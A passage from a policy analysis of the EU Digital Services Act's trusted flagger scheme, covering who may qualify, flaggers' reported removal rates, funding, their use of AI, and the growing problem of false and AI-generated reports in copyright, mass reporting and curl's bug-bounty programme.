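Under the draft, private companies could become trusted flaggers, including those that own the rights they want to enforce. *Private companies can become ‘trusted flaggers,’ EU digital law draft guidance says* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that regulators should examine commercial applicants more closely, particularly their safeguards for independence and objectivity. BVDW says this amounts to unlawful discrimination, because the Act sets the same three conditions for all applicants and doesn't treat a commercial purpose as a sign of unreliability.

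All applicants must meet the same conditions, but the evidence they need can reasonably differ. A brand owner benefits when a counterfeit seller is removed, and may also benefit when a legitimate reseller or a parody is removed. Objectivity is therefore harder to show for a company that reports on its own behalf than for a children's helpline. In line with this, the Act's preamble encourages industry associations to apply on behalf of their members and calls for limiting the number of trusted flaggers so that the status keeps its value.

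Commercial flaggers have a reason to be careful, since a firm that uses its trusted flagger status to sell its services would lose customers if it lost that status. This incentive only works if someone detects the bad notices. The unusable AI-generated notices that Automattic received suggest that sending many poor notices can be profitable, although they came from a single firm, which Automattic doesn't describe as a trusted flagger.

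Money from platforms raises the opposite worry, that a flagger will go easy on its funder. In the draft, the Commission accepts such money as long as the organisation can still act independently. Euroconsumers agrees, and would let regulators ask further questions only when they have concrete grounds for doubt. It describes partnerships with companies as part of its own work, so it has a stake in this rule. A regulator that waits for concrete grounds may never find them, because a flagger that refrains from reporting leaves no record. Routine disclosure of funding would be little work for applicants.

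EDRi's *Trusted Flaggers guide for designation* (2023) cites critics who see trusted flaggers as a way for public and private power to co-opt civil society without accountability. Annual reports and the regulator's power to revoke a flagger's status partly answer this criticism. Neither helps a person whose post was wrongly reported, who has no direct claim against the flagger under Article 22 and must complain to the platform.

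### Public authorities and Frontex

Some public authorities can order platforms to remove content. These orders, covered by Article 9 of the Act, put a platform in a very different position from a notice. In paragraph 31 of the draft, the Commission recommends that such authorities "should not commingle such powers with the trusted flagger status." A department of such an authority could still qualify if it has enough autonomy and cannot issue orders itself.

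Jahangir describes two cases that the Commission uses to illustrate the rule. In the example of good practice, a regulator refuses trusted flagger status to a market surveillance authority that can order removals, because platforms might not know whether it was writing as a trusted flagger or as an authority. In the example of poor practice, a platform treats notices from an autonomous department as orders, although the department has no power to issue orders.

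The Global Network Initiative, in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, considers the exception for autonomous departments too vague. This alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics points out that a police unit without the power to issue orders can still be investigating or prosecuting the person whose post it flags. It would exclude law enforcement altogether, make other government flaggers reapply every two years, and have platforms publish how often they reject government notices. It argues that governments could use notices to avoid the judicial oversight that orders require. This slightly overstates the difference between notices and orders, because Article 9 also covers orders from administrative authorities, which don't need a judge's prior approval.

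EFF and ARTICLE 19 reach a similar conclusion about the police, who already have formal powers. The Act's preamble, however, names police units that look for terrorist content, including Europol's, as bodies that could become trusted flaggers. Paragraph 31 is therefore stricter than the lawmakers' examples, though it would not exclude a police unit that cannot issue orders.

On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform of Frontex, the EU's border agency, which escalated the dispute. According to Jahangir, a new monitoring centre inside Frontex would search public posts for disinformation and for content about people smuggling, unauthorised crossings and violence at borders. It would notify platforms of illegal posts and seek trusted flagger status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove content under Article 9 or hand over information about users under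 Article 10.

The Commission argues that smuggling networks use social media to organise crossings, and that its proposal to give Frontex trusted flagger status respects the difference between a notice and an order. In a letter to two commissioners, 28 human rights organisations have asked it to withdraw the plan, predicting that platforms will in practice treat Frontex's notices as removal orders. Gullo (2026), in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat*, writes for the digital rights group EFF, one of the 28, that the agency has failed to protect people from serious human rights abuses.

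Asha Allen of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe told Jahangir that the proposal contradicts the Commission's own draft. Read literally, it probably does not, because paragraph 31 concerns national authorities that can issue orders, while Frontex is an EU agency that could only request them. But the Commission's reason for the rule applies to Frontex almost as well. A platform would have little to gain by rejecting a Frontex notice, knowing that the agency can ask a national authority to order the same post removed and to demand the user's details.

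Frontex can already send ordinary notices, and national authorities can already issue orders. Trusted flagger status would add speed and better channels. The Commission wants platforms to handle threats to life first, whoever reports them, so the added speed would matter most in less urgent cases, where careful review is easiest to justify. Disinformation is often lawful, and notices about lawful posts have no priority under Article 22. Frontex would still collect those posts, and a platform that receives a notice from a border agency may not check closely whether the post is illegal or merely false.

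Even if the European Parliament and member states adopt the proposal, Frontex would still need to be awarded trusted flagger status. The border agency is based in Warsaw, so under the Act's ordinary rule a Polish regulator would have to decide whether it is objective about posts on migration.

### What keeps the numbers small

Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large online platforms receive, according to a Commission figure that Euroconsumers quotes, so giving those notices priority hardly delays the others. If trusted flaggers sent 100 times as many notices and everyone else sent the same number, their share would rise to about 9%. At 1,000 times as many, it would be half, and priority would give them little advantage. With automated tools, such growth wouldn't require many more organisations.

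Narrow fields of expertise are one limit on how many reports trusted flaggers send. Of the 71 organisations on the list at the end of March, 27 had a single field and only four had seven or more, among them the French child protection group e-Enfance with eight. Wider fields would help victims, since someone who finds a fake nude picture of herself may also face blackmail and threats. But a regulator that has tested an organisation's knowledge of copyright does not know how well it judges hate speech, and the organisation may be no more accurate there than an ordinary user.

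Specialists can also find the notice procedure too narrow. The European Network of Migrant Women's *Submission on the Guidelines on the trusted flagger mechanism* (2026) asks platforms and regulators to consider repeated insults together, because they can amount to unlawful harassment even when no single message does. A notice has to identify specific items, so a campaign of 200 individually lawful messages, which AI makes easy to write, is hard to report this way. If platforms assessed the whole campaign, flaggers could report more of this abuse, but reviewers would have to judge a pattern of behaviour, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

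Manual checking limits volume even more. e-Enfance (2026) spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report, including time with the victim, so one employee can complete about six in a working day. Software could multiply that number, but without a human check the platform would receive guesses instead of the flagger's judgement. Removing the check would make sense only where a match is nearly certain, for example when software finds an exact copy of a file that a person has already judged illegal.

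Regulators also appoint flaggers slowly. At their 2025 pace they would add about 40 a year, and some countries have none. Euroconsumers wants regulators to accept checks that applicants have already passed elsewhere, such as those for bodies that may sue on behalf of consumers. This would save paperwork without much risk, though a good record in court doesn't prove that an organisation writes accurate notices. Cutting the checks on accuracy would be more dangerous, because one national regulator's mistake gives an organisation priority on platforms in all 27 EU countries, with no end date.

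A regulator could admit flaggers more quickly if it supervised them more closely afterwards, for example by having independent lawyers check a random sample of each organisation's notices every year. The sample would have to include notices that platforms rejected, and the lawyers would need to judge each notice without seeing the platform's decision. Otherwise the flaggers that report what platforms overlook would be rated worst.

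## What trusted flaggers have achieved so far

Trusted flaggers' annual reports for 2025 are the first to cover a year in which dozens of organisations held the status. The reported removal rates range from 45% to 99.8%, but each organisation did its own counting and used its own method.

### Removal rates by organisation

The largest numbers appear in Point de Contact's *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026). This French association takes reports of illegal content from the public and from partner hotlines abroad. It received 122,317 in 2025, nearly three times as many as the year before, and judged 45,825 items illegal. INHOPE, the international network of such hotlines, gives 45,086 in *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). Point de Contact sent 29,640 notices, and 97% of the items they covered are no longer accessible in France. It sent no notice about the other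 illegal items because a partner hotline abroad took over or the content had already disappeared.

Point de Contact sent 90% of these notices to one company, the French hosting firm OVHcloud. Child abuse networks were uploading images to a site OVHcloud hosted, and the firm removed every item reported in the 26,543 notices it received. The removal rate for the other 3,097 notices was 73%.

The Lithuanian think tank Debunk.org has the highest rate of action on its reports. It reported only to Meta, mostly about Facebook adverts for fake shops, investment fraud, illegal gambling and banned medical products. According to its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work*, it sent 1,468 reports covering 26,255 Facebook pages between April and December, and Meta acted on 99.8% of the reports. Removing the pages also removed about 5.9 million adverts.

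Meta took 75.4 hours on average to decide, with weekly averages ranging from 7.4 to 332.8 hours. Debunk.org reported one scheme in which fraudsters posed as Europol and other authorities and promised refunds to people who had already lost money to scams. Individual adverts often ran for only 6 to 15 hours, so at Meta's average speed most would have ended long before a decision. Removing the page after that still stops it from running more adverts.

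According to the *Transparency Report 2025* from e-Enfance, a French child protection group, TikTok removed 83% of the items the group reported, Instagram 55.5%, Snapchat 43%, YouTube 34.5%, Facebook 30% and X 23%. TikTok received more than half of the notices, which raises the overall removal rate considerably.

HateAid's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026) covers the seven months after the German organisation became a trusted flagger in June 2025. Platforms deleted less than half of the items reported by ÖIAT, an Austrian institute that runs an internet ombudsman service and a scam watchlist, according to its *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025* (2026). The Austrian children's helpline Rat auf Draht did much better with a small number of cases, according to its own *Trusted Flagger Jahresbericht 2025*.

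| Organisation | Main content | Items reported | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunk.org | Scam and gambling adverts | 26,255 pages in 1,468 reports | 99.8% of reports |
| Point de Contact | Child abuse images | 29,640 | 97% |
| Point de Contact, without OVHcloud | Sexual images of adults and children | 3,097 | 73% |
| Rat auf Draht | Sexual blackmail, glorified violence | 64 | 84% |
| e-Enfance, nine services with published counts | Harassment and intimate images | 1,841 | 67% |
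| HateAid | Insults and intimate images | 420 | 65% |
| ÖIAT | Scam adverts, glorified violence | 456 | 45% |

### Why the rates differ

Platforms and hosts are most likely to remove an item when the item itself proves the offence. Point de Contact achieved a removal rate of 99.88% for child protection content, according to the EU portal Better Internet for Kids. INHOPE reports a rate of 64% for intimate images shared without consent. The rate was about 50% for hate speech and similar offences.

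ÖIAT noticed the same pattern. Platforms quickly deleted posts that linked to phishing sites but often left up photographs published without the consent of the person shown. A reviewer judging such a photograph has to weigh that person's interests against those of whoever published it.

Removal rates also differ by kind of service. Web hosts and access providers, excluding OVHcloud, removed 75% of the items that Point de Contact reported, compared with 58% for very large online platforms. But about two thirds of the notices to very large platforms concerned hate speech and similar offences, which every kind of service removes less often. Point de Contact's *Les discours de haine en ligne* (2026) reports that 91% of the hate content it identified in 2025 was on X. For sexual offences against adults, the very large platforms removed 86% and the hosts only 60%, so the low overall rate for intimate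 images is mainly due to hosts.

Organisations also choose what to report. Rat auf Draht received 174 reports and passed on 64. It judged 73 to be lawful and couldn't check or find the rest. It reported 17 Instagram accounts, nearly all for blackmailing people with nude pictures, and Instagram removed them all. Instagram removed only slightly more than half of the items reported by e-Enfance, which also works with young victims but handles a wider range of harassment.

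A flagger can raise its removal rate by reporting only obvious cases, which the platform might have removed after an ordinary user's report. The removal rate alone therefore isn't enough to identify the best flaggers.

Some services never answer trusted flaggers' notices. Platforms removed 65% of the 420 items HateAid reported, but 91% of those where they decided whether the item was illegal. Much of the difference comes from pornography sites, which removed 15 of the 103 items HateAid reported to them and didn't respond to 86 of the notices. Without these sites, HateAid's removal rate would have been 81%.

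Trusted flaggers don't all count removals in the same way. Point de Contact counts an item as removed if people in France can no longer open it, even if the service never replied. Some of those items may have disappeared for other reasons, such as the poster deleting them. HateAid's 271 removals include 51 items that platforms blocked only in Germany. e-Enfance considers such blocks inadequate for intimate images and bullying, because the content can still circulate abroad.

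### What priority adds

Comparing trusted flaggers' results with those of ordinary notices gives a better idea of how much the status helps. The Slovak association digiQ made such a comparison when it monitored hate speech in 2025. Platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content that digiQ reported through special channels for expert organisations, according to *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, a summary by INACH, an international network of groups that oppose online hate.

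Ordinary notices under Article 16 did much worse. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess them. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content online, including some that incited violence or supported crimes against humanity.

digiQ became a trusted flagger only in March 2026, so the special channels it used in 2025 were probably voluntary ones. The comparison therefore suggests that expert access helps, but doesn't measure the effect of Article 22. Ordinary reports also do better in some other samples. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) gives removal rates after ordinary users' reports of hate speech of 61.6% for TikTok, 60.4% for Facebook, 39.2% for Instagram and 26.9% for YouTube.

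When HateAid sent Facebook ordinary reports in 2025, the platform removed 41% of the items. When HateAid reported as a trusted flagger, Facebook removed 172 of 182 items (95%) and handled 73% of the notices in under 24 hours. The two sets of items were different, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap is so large.

Meta told HateAid that 169 of these 172 items broke Facebook's own rules. Most of HateAid's Facebook notices concerned insults, which Facebook had often left up when HateAid reported them as an ordinary user. Facebook's ordinary reporting process probably misses many violations of these rules that reviewers recognise when a trusted flagger sends a reasoned notice.

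On X, trusted flagger status made no visible difference. X removed about 67% of HateAid's items after ordinary reports and 66% after trusted flagger notices. It already responded quickly, so priority could save little time. Respect im Netz (2026), another German trusted flagger, received all of X's answers on the day it sent its requests, and on average within an hour. X answered all 65 of e-Enfance's notices but removed only 15 of the items.

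Legal priority also had little to do with Point de Contact's high removal rate. Article 22 binds only online platforms, which received 715 of the association's 29,640 notices. OVHcloud, which received 26,543, had no duty to put them first, and neither did the other hosts and access providers, which received the remaining 2,382. Point de Contact wants the duty extended to hosts, access providers and search engines. This could be useful for intimate images, because many hosts respond badly to notices about them, but priority only affects how soon a host looks at a notice, so it wouldn't help much with hosts that ignore notices altogether.

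### Notices missing from official counts

Little of this work appears in the platforms' figures. TikTok counted 120 actions after trusted flaggers' notices in the second half of 2025, while e-Enfance alone recorded 845 removals on TikTok over the whole year. Facebook counted 1,116 such actions in the same half-year, while Debunk.org counted 26,255 removed pages in nine months.

Trusted flaggers have noticed the discrepancy. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, interviewed eight people from seven of these organisations in late 2025 and then held an online workshop with some of them. They showed participants the EU public database's data on trusted flaggers. One participant thought fewer than ten of their organisation's notices appeared there, although it had sent dozens. Another said the data did "not reflect reality".

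Platforms probably file many of these removals as breaches of their own rules, as LinkedIn and Pinterest do with content that also breaks the law. The reasons Meta gave HateAid fit this explanation. Platforms may also count a notice with 20 links as one action. Whatever the cause, anyone who judges the scheme by the official counts will underestimate it, and a regulator can't use them to check a flagger's annual report.

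### Unpaid work

Trusted flagger status brings no money. Participants told Sekwenz and colleagues that they did the work alongside their other duties, and one knew of organisations that hadn't applied because there was no compensation. One participant's organisation spent more than 200 hours on its application over six or seven months, and HateAid's took eight months. e-Enfance can handle 160 to 200 cases in 200 hours.

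Sekwenz and colleagues invited 46 trusted flaggers, of which seven (15%) took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to do so. The researchers didn't interview platforms or regulators. But several annual reports describe the same practical problems, especially limits on how much a flagger can submit at once.

Meta accepts at most 20 links per notice. Another platform accepts 10 and sends the flagger a form link that expires after an hour. One interview participant described splitting a single investigation into 20, 30 or 60 reports, recording when each confirmation arrived and checking when each item came down. Some participants got around Meta's limit by adding more links in the text field, but worried that these wouldn't appear in the platform's confirmations or in the public database.

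The German consumer federation vzbv, also a trusted flagger, has similar complaints. heise online's *Digital Services Act* describes how vzbv staff had to report automatically generated adverts by hand, using a form with room for ten entries. Facebook took seven days to react to a report about a fake animal sanctuary that sold "handmade" cow shoes for €25, available on Temu for €3.

Large batches can also fail for reasons other than the form. When ÖIAT put several scam adverts into one notice, Facebook usually left them up and often took more than three weeks to respond. Debunk.org nearly always succeeded when it reported entire pages to Facebook with archived evidence of how they were connected. It also selected pages that broke Meta's own advertising and community rules, so Meta's reviewers didn't have to assess national law.

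The organisations get their funding from different sources. Point de Contact's member platforms, including Meta, Google, TikTok and X, paid 12% of its budget in 2025. X left in 2026 and stopped paying. HateAid refuses money from social networks, and ÖIAT received less than 0.5% of its income from platforms.

Point de Contact proposes an EU fund for trusted flaggers, financed by a share of the fines that platforms pay under the Digital Services Act. Flaggers would then not have to depend on the companies they report to. But fines are an irregular source of income, and flaggers funded by them would gain from every penalty against a platform. Regular funding from the EU budget would avoid both problems.

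### What flaggers report about synthetic content

Trusted flaggers already report a good deal of synthetic content, but they record it by offence rather than by how it was made. HateAid reported 168 sexual deepfakes and real intimate images, but does not give separate totals. ÖIAT puts AI-generated war videos in the same category as hate speech and terrorist content. Such figures cannot provide a removal rate for synthetic content, but the examples are varied enough to be useful.

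Fraud seems to be the easiest case. The gambling adverts that Debunk.org reported included deepfakes of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo and imitations of news programmes. Analysts identified them by spotting visual flaws, comparing them with genuine footage and using software that looks for recurring patterns. Meta removed nearly everything that Debunk.org reported, and it didn't have to decide whether a video was fake, because an advert that promises guaranteed winnings from an unlicensed casino is deceptive whoever appears in it.

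AI-generated war videos are harder for trusted flaggers to get removed. ÖIAT sent TikTok 75 notices in 2025, many of them about such videos or about posts that glorified violence or denied the extent of the Holocaust. TikTok left most of the items online. The AI Act's duty to label deepfakes didn't apply yet, so ÖIAT presumably had to show that a video broke some other law. TikTok's form allows only 400 characters of explanation and no attachments, which makes it hard to submit evidence such as the original footage.

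Victims of sexual deepfakes often face sites that don't respond. HateAid's 103 notices to pornography sites concerned deepfakes and real intimate images, and some of the sites had no reporting form. In those cases, HateAid wrote to the operator or, if the site didn't name one, to the company that hosted it. Better proof that an image is fake would do little for these victims, because nobody had disputed that their images were fake.

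Point de Contact (2025) warned that AI tools were making sexual deepfakes more common. In the following year, the amount of gender-based and sexual cyberviolence it recorded rose by 250%, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Point de Contact annual report 2025*. The figure covers both real and generated images, so it doesn't show how much AI contributed. Point de Contact also believes its new status made it better known, which may explain some of the rise.

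### Using AI to find items and write notices

Several trusted flaggers use AI to look for illegal content. Sekwenz and colleagues spoke to an organisation that protects products and consumers, whose tools scan platforms for infringing items, and to a hotline whose software generates lists of suspected illegal content. Participants stressed that people had to review the results. Debunk.org uses software to collect adverts from Meta's public library and to find accounts that promote the same fraudulent websites.

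These methods need searchable data. ÖIAT found that keyword search worked poorly in TikTok's advert library and was missing from Google's, so users have to know the advertiser or the web address already. Someone investigating a new scam usually knows neither. This may be one reason why Debunk.org's large numbers all come from Meta.

Other flaggers use software mainly to sort what people send them. Point de Contact uses hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and Google's Content Safety API, which helps staff find the most sensitive images first. HateAid used no AI or other automation to find content in 2025. It learned of 85% of its items through its work with victims, who usually knew what had happened to them.

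People still seem to write most of the notices. HateAid's lawyers name the law and explain how the post breaks it, while Debunk.org fills in a standard template for each case. A language model could quickly draft such explanations and shorten them for YouTube's form, which allows 200 characters to explain why a video is illegal. A lawyer would have to check that the model hadn't invented a legal argument or left out the decisive fact. This would take less time than writing the notice, as long as the lawyer had already studied the post.

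### How much one person can check

Point de Contact's four lawyers processed 79,691 reports in 2025, about 20,000 each. If each lawyer worked 220 seven-hour days, that was about 90 reports a day, at less than five minutes per report. Another 42,600 reports remained unprocessed, enough work for two more lawyers at the same pace.

e-Enfance's staff work at about a fifteenth of that speed. Six cases a day come to roughly 1,300 a year. e-Enfance's *Rapport de transparence 2025* (2026) explains that the 60 to 75 minutes per case include listening to the caller, discussing the case with colleagues and writing the notices. Point de Contact's lawyers mostly assess images that somebody else has found, many of them from the same site, and software recognises some copies.

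Hate speech probably falls in between. If a lawyer needs 15 minutes (a guess) to assess a post and write a reasoned notice, they can complete about 28 a day, or 6,000 a year. A flagger can therefore expect one full-time employee to handle between 1,300 and 20,000 reports a year, depending on how much of the work involves victims and how similar the items are. The employee will send fewer notices than that, because many reports concern lawful content. Point de Contact sent about 7,400 notices per lawyer.

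Better tools would help the two kinds of organisation to very different degrees. Suppose a helpline's typical 70-minute case includes 30 minutes of writing, filling in forms and chasing replies. Software that cut this to five minutes would let each employee handle nine cases a day instead of six. Even with no paperwork, the 40 minutes spent with the victim and with colleagues would limit each employee to about ten.

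e-Enfance says that the lack of a common form and of an API for sending notices makes the work slow. For helplines like this, the main benefit of an API would be less paperwork. Debunk.org would benefit more. At 20 links per notice, its 26,255 pages required at least 1,313 separate submissions to Meta, whereas software could send them all without anyone filling in a form.

Grouping related items could save even more time. The refund scam that Debunk.org investigated used more than 1,100 pages and over 50,000 adverts, but only about 460 web domains. Checking every advert for five minutes would take more than 4,000 hours, while doing the same for every domain would take about 38. But a mistake about one domain would affect every page that links to it, including pages run by people whose accounts the fraudsters had hijacked. A flagger that works this way should use some of the time it saves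 to check each domain again.

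## Guarding against false reports, including those written by AI

Many reports are wrong because the sender made an honest mistake or judged the other side too harshly. But some people report content they know is lawful, because they want a competitor or critic off the platform. They did this long before generative AI, and the best figures on it come from copyright.

### False copyright claims

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects platforms from liability for their users' copyright infringements if the platforms promptly remove material identified in a valid notice. The user can object with a counter-notice, but by then the material is usually offline. Someone who falsely claims to own a video can therefore often get it removed, at least temporarily.

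YouTube has several tools for such claims and opens the more powerful ones only to selected rightsholders. Its reviewers class a request as abusive if they think the sender deliberately made a false claim of ownership. YouTube published these results for the second half of 2023:

| Tool | Abusive | Invalid for other reasons | Video removed | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
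| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool (restricted) | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform (restricted) | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% | 1.5% |

YouTube describes four common types of people who abuse its copyright tools. Some impersonate a celebrity or a large company, some want to remove a competitor's videos, some want to remove criticism, and others pretend that they published a work first. The company closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse these tools.

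More than 6% of requests sent through YouTube's public copyright form in 2025 were abusive, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders contested 9.9% of the removals made through that form, or about 267,000. Together, these figures imply about 2.7 million removals and at least 170,000 abusive requests. The abuse rate was about the same as in 2023, so AI hadn't visibly increased it by the end of 2025. But YouTube can count only the false claims it recognises, and it may accept better-written ones and count them as ordinary removals.

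Restricting access seems to keep out most fraud, but it doesn't prevent mistakes. Content ID, YouTube's automated system, compares videos with reference files supplied by a few thousand approved rightsholders. It produced 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of them and won about 67%, or roughly 8.7 million, because the claimant withdrew or didn't answer. One faulty reference file can affect thousands of videos.

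Outsiders can also get into a restricted system through someone who has access. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes claims against the YouTube videos of Murphy Campbell, a singer from North Carolina. The songs had been in the public domain for more than a century. The claimant filed through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID.

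Google (2023) sued two men in Vietnam, accusing them of sending its search engine fraudulent copyright notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. They had used at least 65 Google accounts and seemed to be connected with sellers of printed T-shirts who wanted competing shops removed from the search results, according to Techdirt's *Vietnamese Duo Hit With Injunction After 117,000 Bogus DMCA Claims* (2024). The men ignored the lawsuit and Google won. Google said in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the notices led to the removal of more than 100,000 businesses' websites and the loss of millions of dollars and thousands of hours of work. It may have counted web addresses as websites, since one shop has many pages, but either way most of the notices seem to have worked.

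Other false claims target journalists. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* describes how YouTube removed the channel of the news outlet Monitori after false copyright complaints. The man behind the complaints offered to withdraw them for $380 per video. YouTube later restored the channel. Within days of the channel's removal, Facebook had also taken down Monitori's page because of another false claim. Reporters couldn't identify who sent it.

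Google has removed thousands of articles from its search results after spurious requests, according to Waugh's *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* (2026). Even a brief removal can be useful to the person who requested it, because a news story gets most of its readers in the first few days. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes a notice that made an article about a firm selling search-engine promotion disappear briefly.

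Software can now file such claims automatically. In *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, Gault (2026) describes how a company founded only the year before claimed to own Samantha Shokin's five-year-old recording of a Bulgarian folk song. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), the company, Media Nov Records, fills YouTube with AI-generated videos and sells a tool that files takedown claims automatically. YouTube removed Shokin's video and rejected both her appeals. When the news site 404 Media wrote to Media Nov, the company dropped the claim within minutes, saying the video had no views or revenue, although it had 125,000 views.

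US law makes people who knowingly misrepresent an infringement liable for damages, but a recent ruling makes that law harder to use. Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, reports that a federal court in Massachusetts held that a subjective belief in infringement is enough to avoid liability, even if the belief is unreasonable and self-serving. The digital rights group EFF represents the journalists and will appeal. If the ruling stands, the target of a false claim will have to prove what the sender believed, which will be especially difficult if software sent the claim and nobody had looked at the video.

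### Mass reporting of critics

In mass reporting, many accounts report one target together to get it removed. It works best on platforms that treat the number of reports as evidence or automatically restrict an item once enough people have reported it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of false reporting. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked the chatbot to edit status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. According to the status reports, operators provoked a dissident called Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of reports against his replies, after which X restricted the account. Another operation used more than 50 fake accounts to harass a pro-Taiwan account and report it for invented violations. The user also described false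 reports that used AI-generated screenshots as evidence, and an attempt to get a takedown using forged US county court documents.

OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025 and that impostor accounts filled the search results for Hui's name. It couldn't confirm that anyone had sent the false reports, so X may have restricted the account for another reason. The accounts of Hui and two other targets were still active at the end of November. Officials may also have exaggerated in the status reports, since they have an interest in telling their superiors that an operation worked.

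AI seems to have played a supporting role. The user's unit claimed to run Chinese AI models on its own computers for monitoring, translation and writing, but it still needed many people, including 300 operators in a single province, according to one status report. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, called the operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). AI could make similar campaigns possible for groups that can't pay hundreds of people.

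### What AI changes

Writing a convincing false report used to take effort. Someone who wanted to send 500 had to write 500 explanations or reuse the same text, which exposed the campaign. Reviewers could reasonably treat a long, fluent notice that cited the right law as a sign that the sender was serious. A language model can now write 500 different notices, each tailored to the reported post, within minutes and for very little money.

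The sender can also invent evidence, so a reviewer should give a screenshot of a message little weight if the platform can look up the original. Evidence that can be checked elsewhere, such as the politician's public denial or the original news footage, is as useful as before. Demanding long explanations from everyone also makes less sense, because liars can now write them with little effort, while honest people who don't use AI still have to spend the time. This supports Meta's decision to let people pick a category instead of giving a legal explanation.

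Software already sends copyright reports in enormous numbers. Fifteen years ago, Google Search received 250,000 removal requests in a year; in 2025 it received more than five billion, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Van der Sar counted another 3.4 billion between early May and early December 2026, or about 16 million a day, in *Google’s Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Most of the addresses reported by the largest sender in November weren't in Google's index. Google can cope with such requests because software can check instantly whether a page is in the index. It's much harder when someone has to judge whether a joke is a threat, or whether a woman agreed to the publication of a picture.

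The documented cases of AI-assisted false reporting are modest so far. One firm sent Automattic hundreds of unusable AI-generated notices, software projects received invented bug reports, and a Chinese operator claimed to have used fake screenshots. There seems to be no public record of anyone using AI to write tens of thousands of convincing reports to bury a platform's genuine ones, but the fear is reasonable because this wouldn't be technically difficult. A platform might also mistake such a campaign for its users becoming less careful.

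### The curl project

Software security offers the best evidence of what happens when AI makes reports easy to produce. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. A small team checks reports of security holes in it, much as reviewers check reports of harmful posts. According to daniel.haxx.se's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the project began paying for valid reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a service that manages them. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000.

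*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) summarises a talk about false security reports by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. About one report in six used to describe a real security flaw, but by early 2026 it was one in 20 or 30. A report from May 2025 looked credible and included test output, but the output was fake and the function it described as flawed didn't exist in curl. Stenberg spent far too much time on it. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little, but offenders who were banned could open new accounts the next day.

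The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that fewer reports were arriving but some were still AI-generated nonsense. In March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the flood, according to daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Almost all of them showed signs of AI use. If the estimates are right, the team was confirming six to nine times as many vulnerability reports as at the worst point of 2025.

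Ending the rewards probably explains little of this improvement. When Stenberg asked other projects, people from more than 25, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. They chose to answer, so this wasn't a representative survey, but curl's decision can't have changed what other projects received. Better AI models are the more likely cause. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that made-up reports had practically disappeared since spring, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

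The team was nevertheless in more trouble than before. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* counted more than one new report a day on average. In October, about ten a day arrived for several days in a row, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). Even at two hours each, ten reports a day would take 20 hours of work.

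The curl project decided to handle less serious flaws in public from 26 October so that outsiders could share the work. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team could quickly assess over 90% of past submissions as below high severity, and that reporters rarely understate a problem. A platform that sorts reports by the severity the sender chose should expect exaggeration too.

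Even a deliberate, well-run scan produces reports that someone has to sort. According to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se), a free security service from the AI company Anthropic sent curl a single email in November claiming 45 vulnerabilities. The team confirmed five. Of the others, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong, since following its advice would have created the flaw it warned of.

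curl's experience carries over to content moderation only in part. Careless reporters sent many of curl's bad reports, and better models make careless people more accurate without any effort on their part. A person who reports a lawful post in order to silence its author won't become more honest with a better model, only more convincing. Bug reports are also easier to verify, because a developer can run the test that comes with them. But platforms should expect the same overload from reports that are correct. If AI assistants help millions of people write good notices, the notices will need answers, whether or not anyone is abusing the system.

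### A flood of false reports

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 reports a day, 40% of them correct, and its reviewers can handle 12,000. The reviewers read every report and find all 4,000 violations. Then somebody adds 40,000 false reports a day, which look just like the honest ones. Only 8% of the 50,000 reports are now correct. If reviewers pick reports at random, they find about 960 violations a day instead of 4,000. After a week, 266,000 reports are waiting, about 21,000 of them correct.

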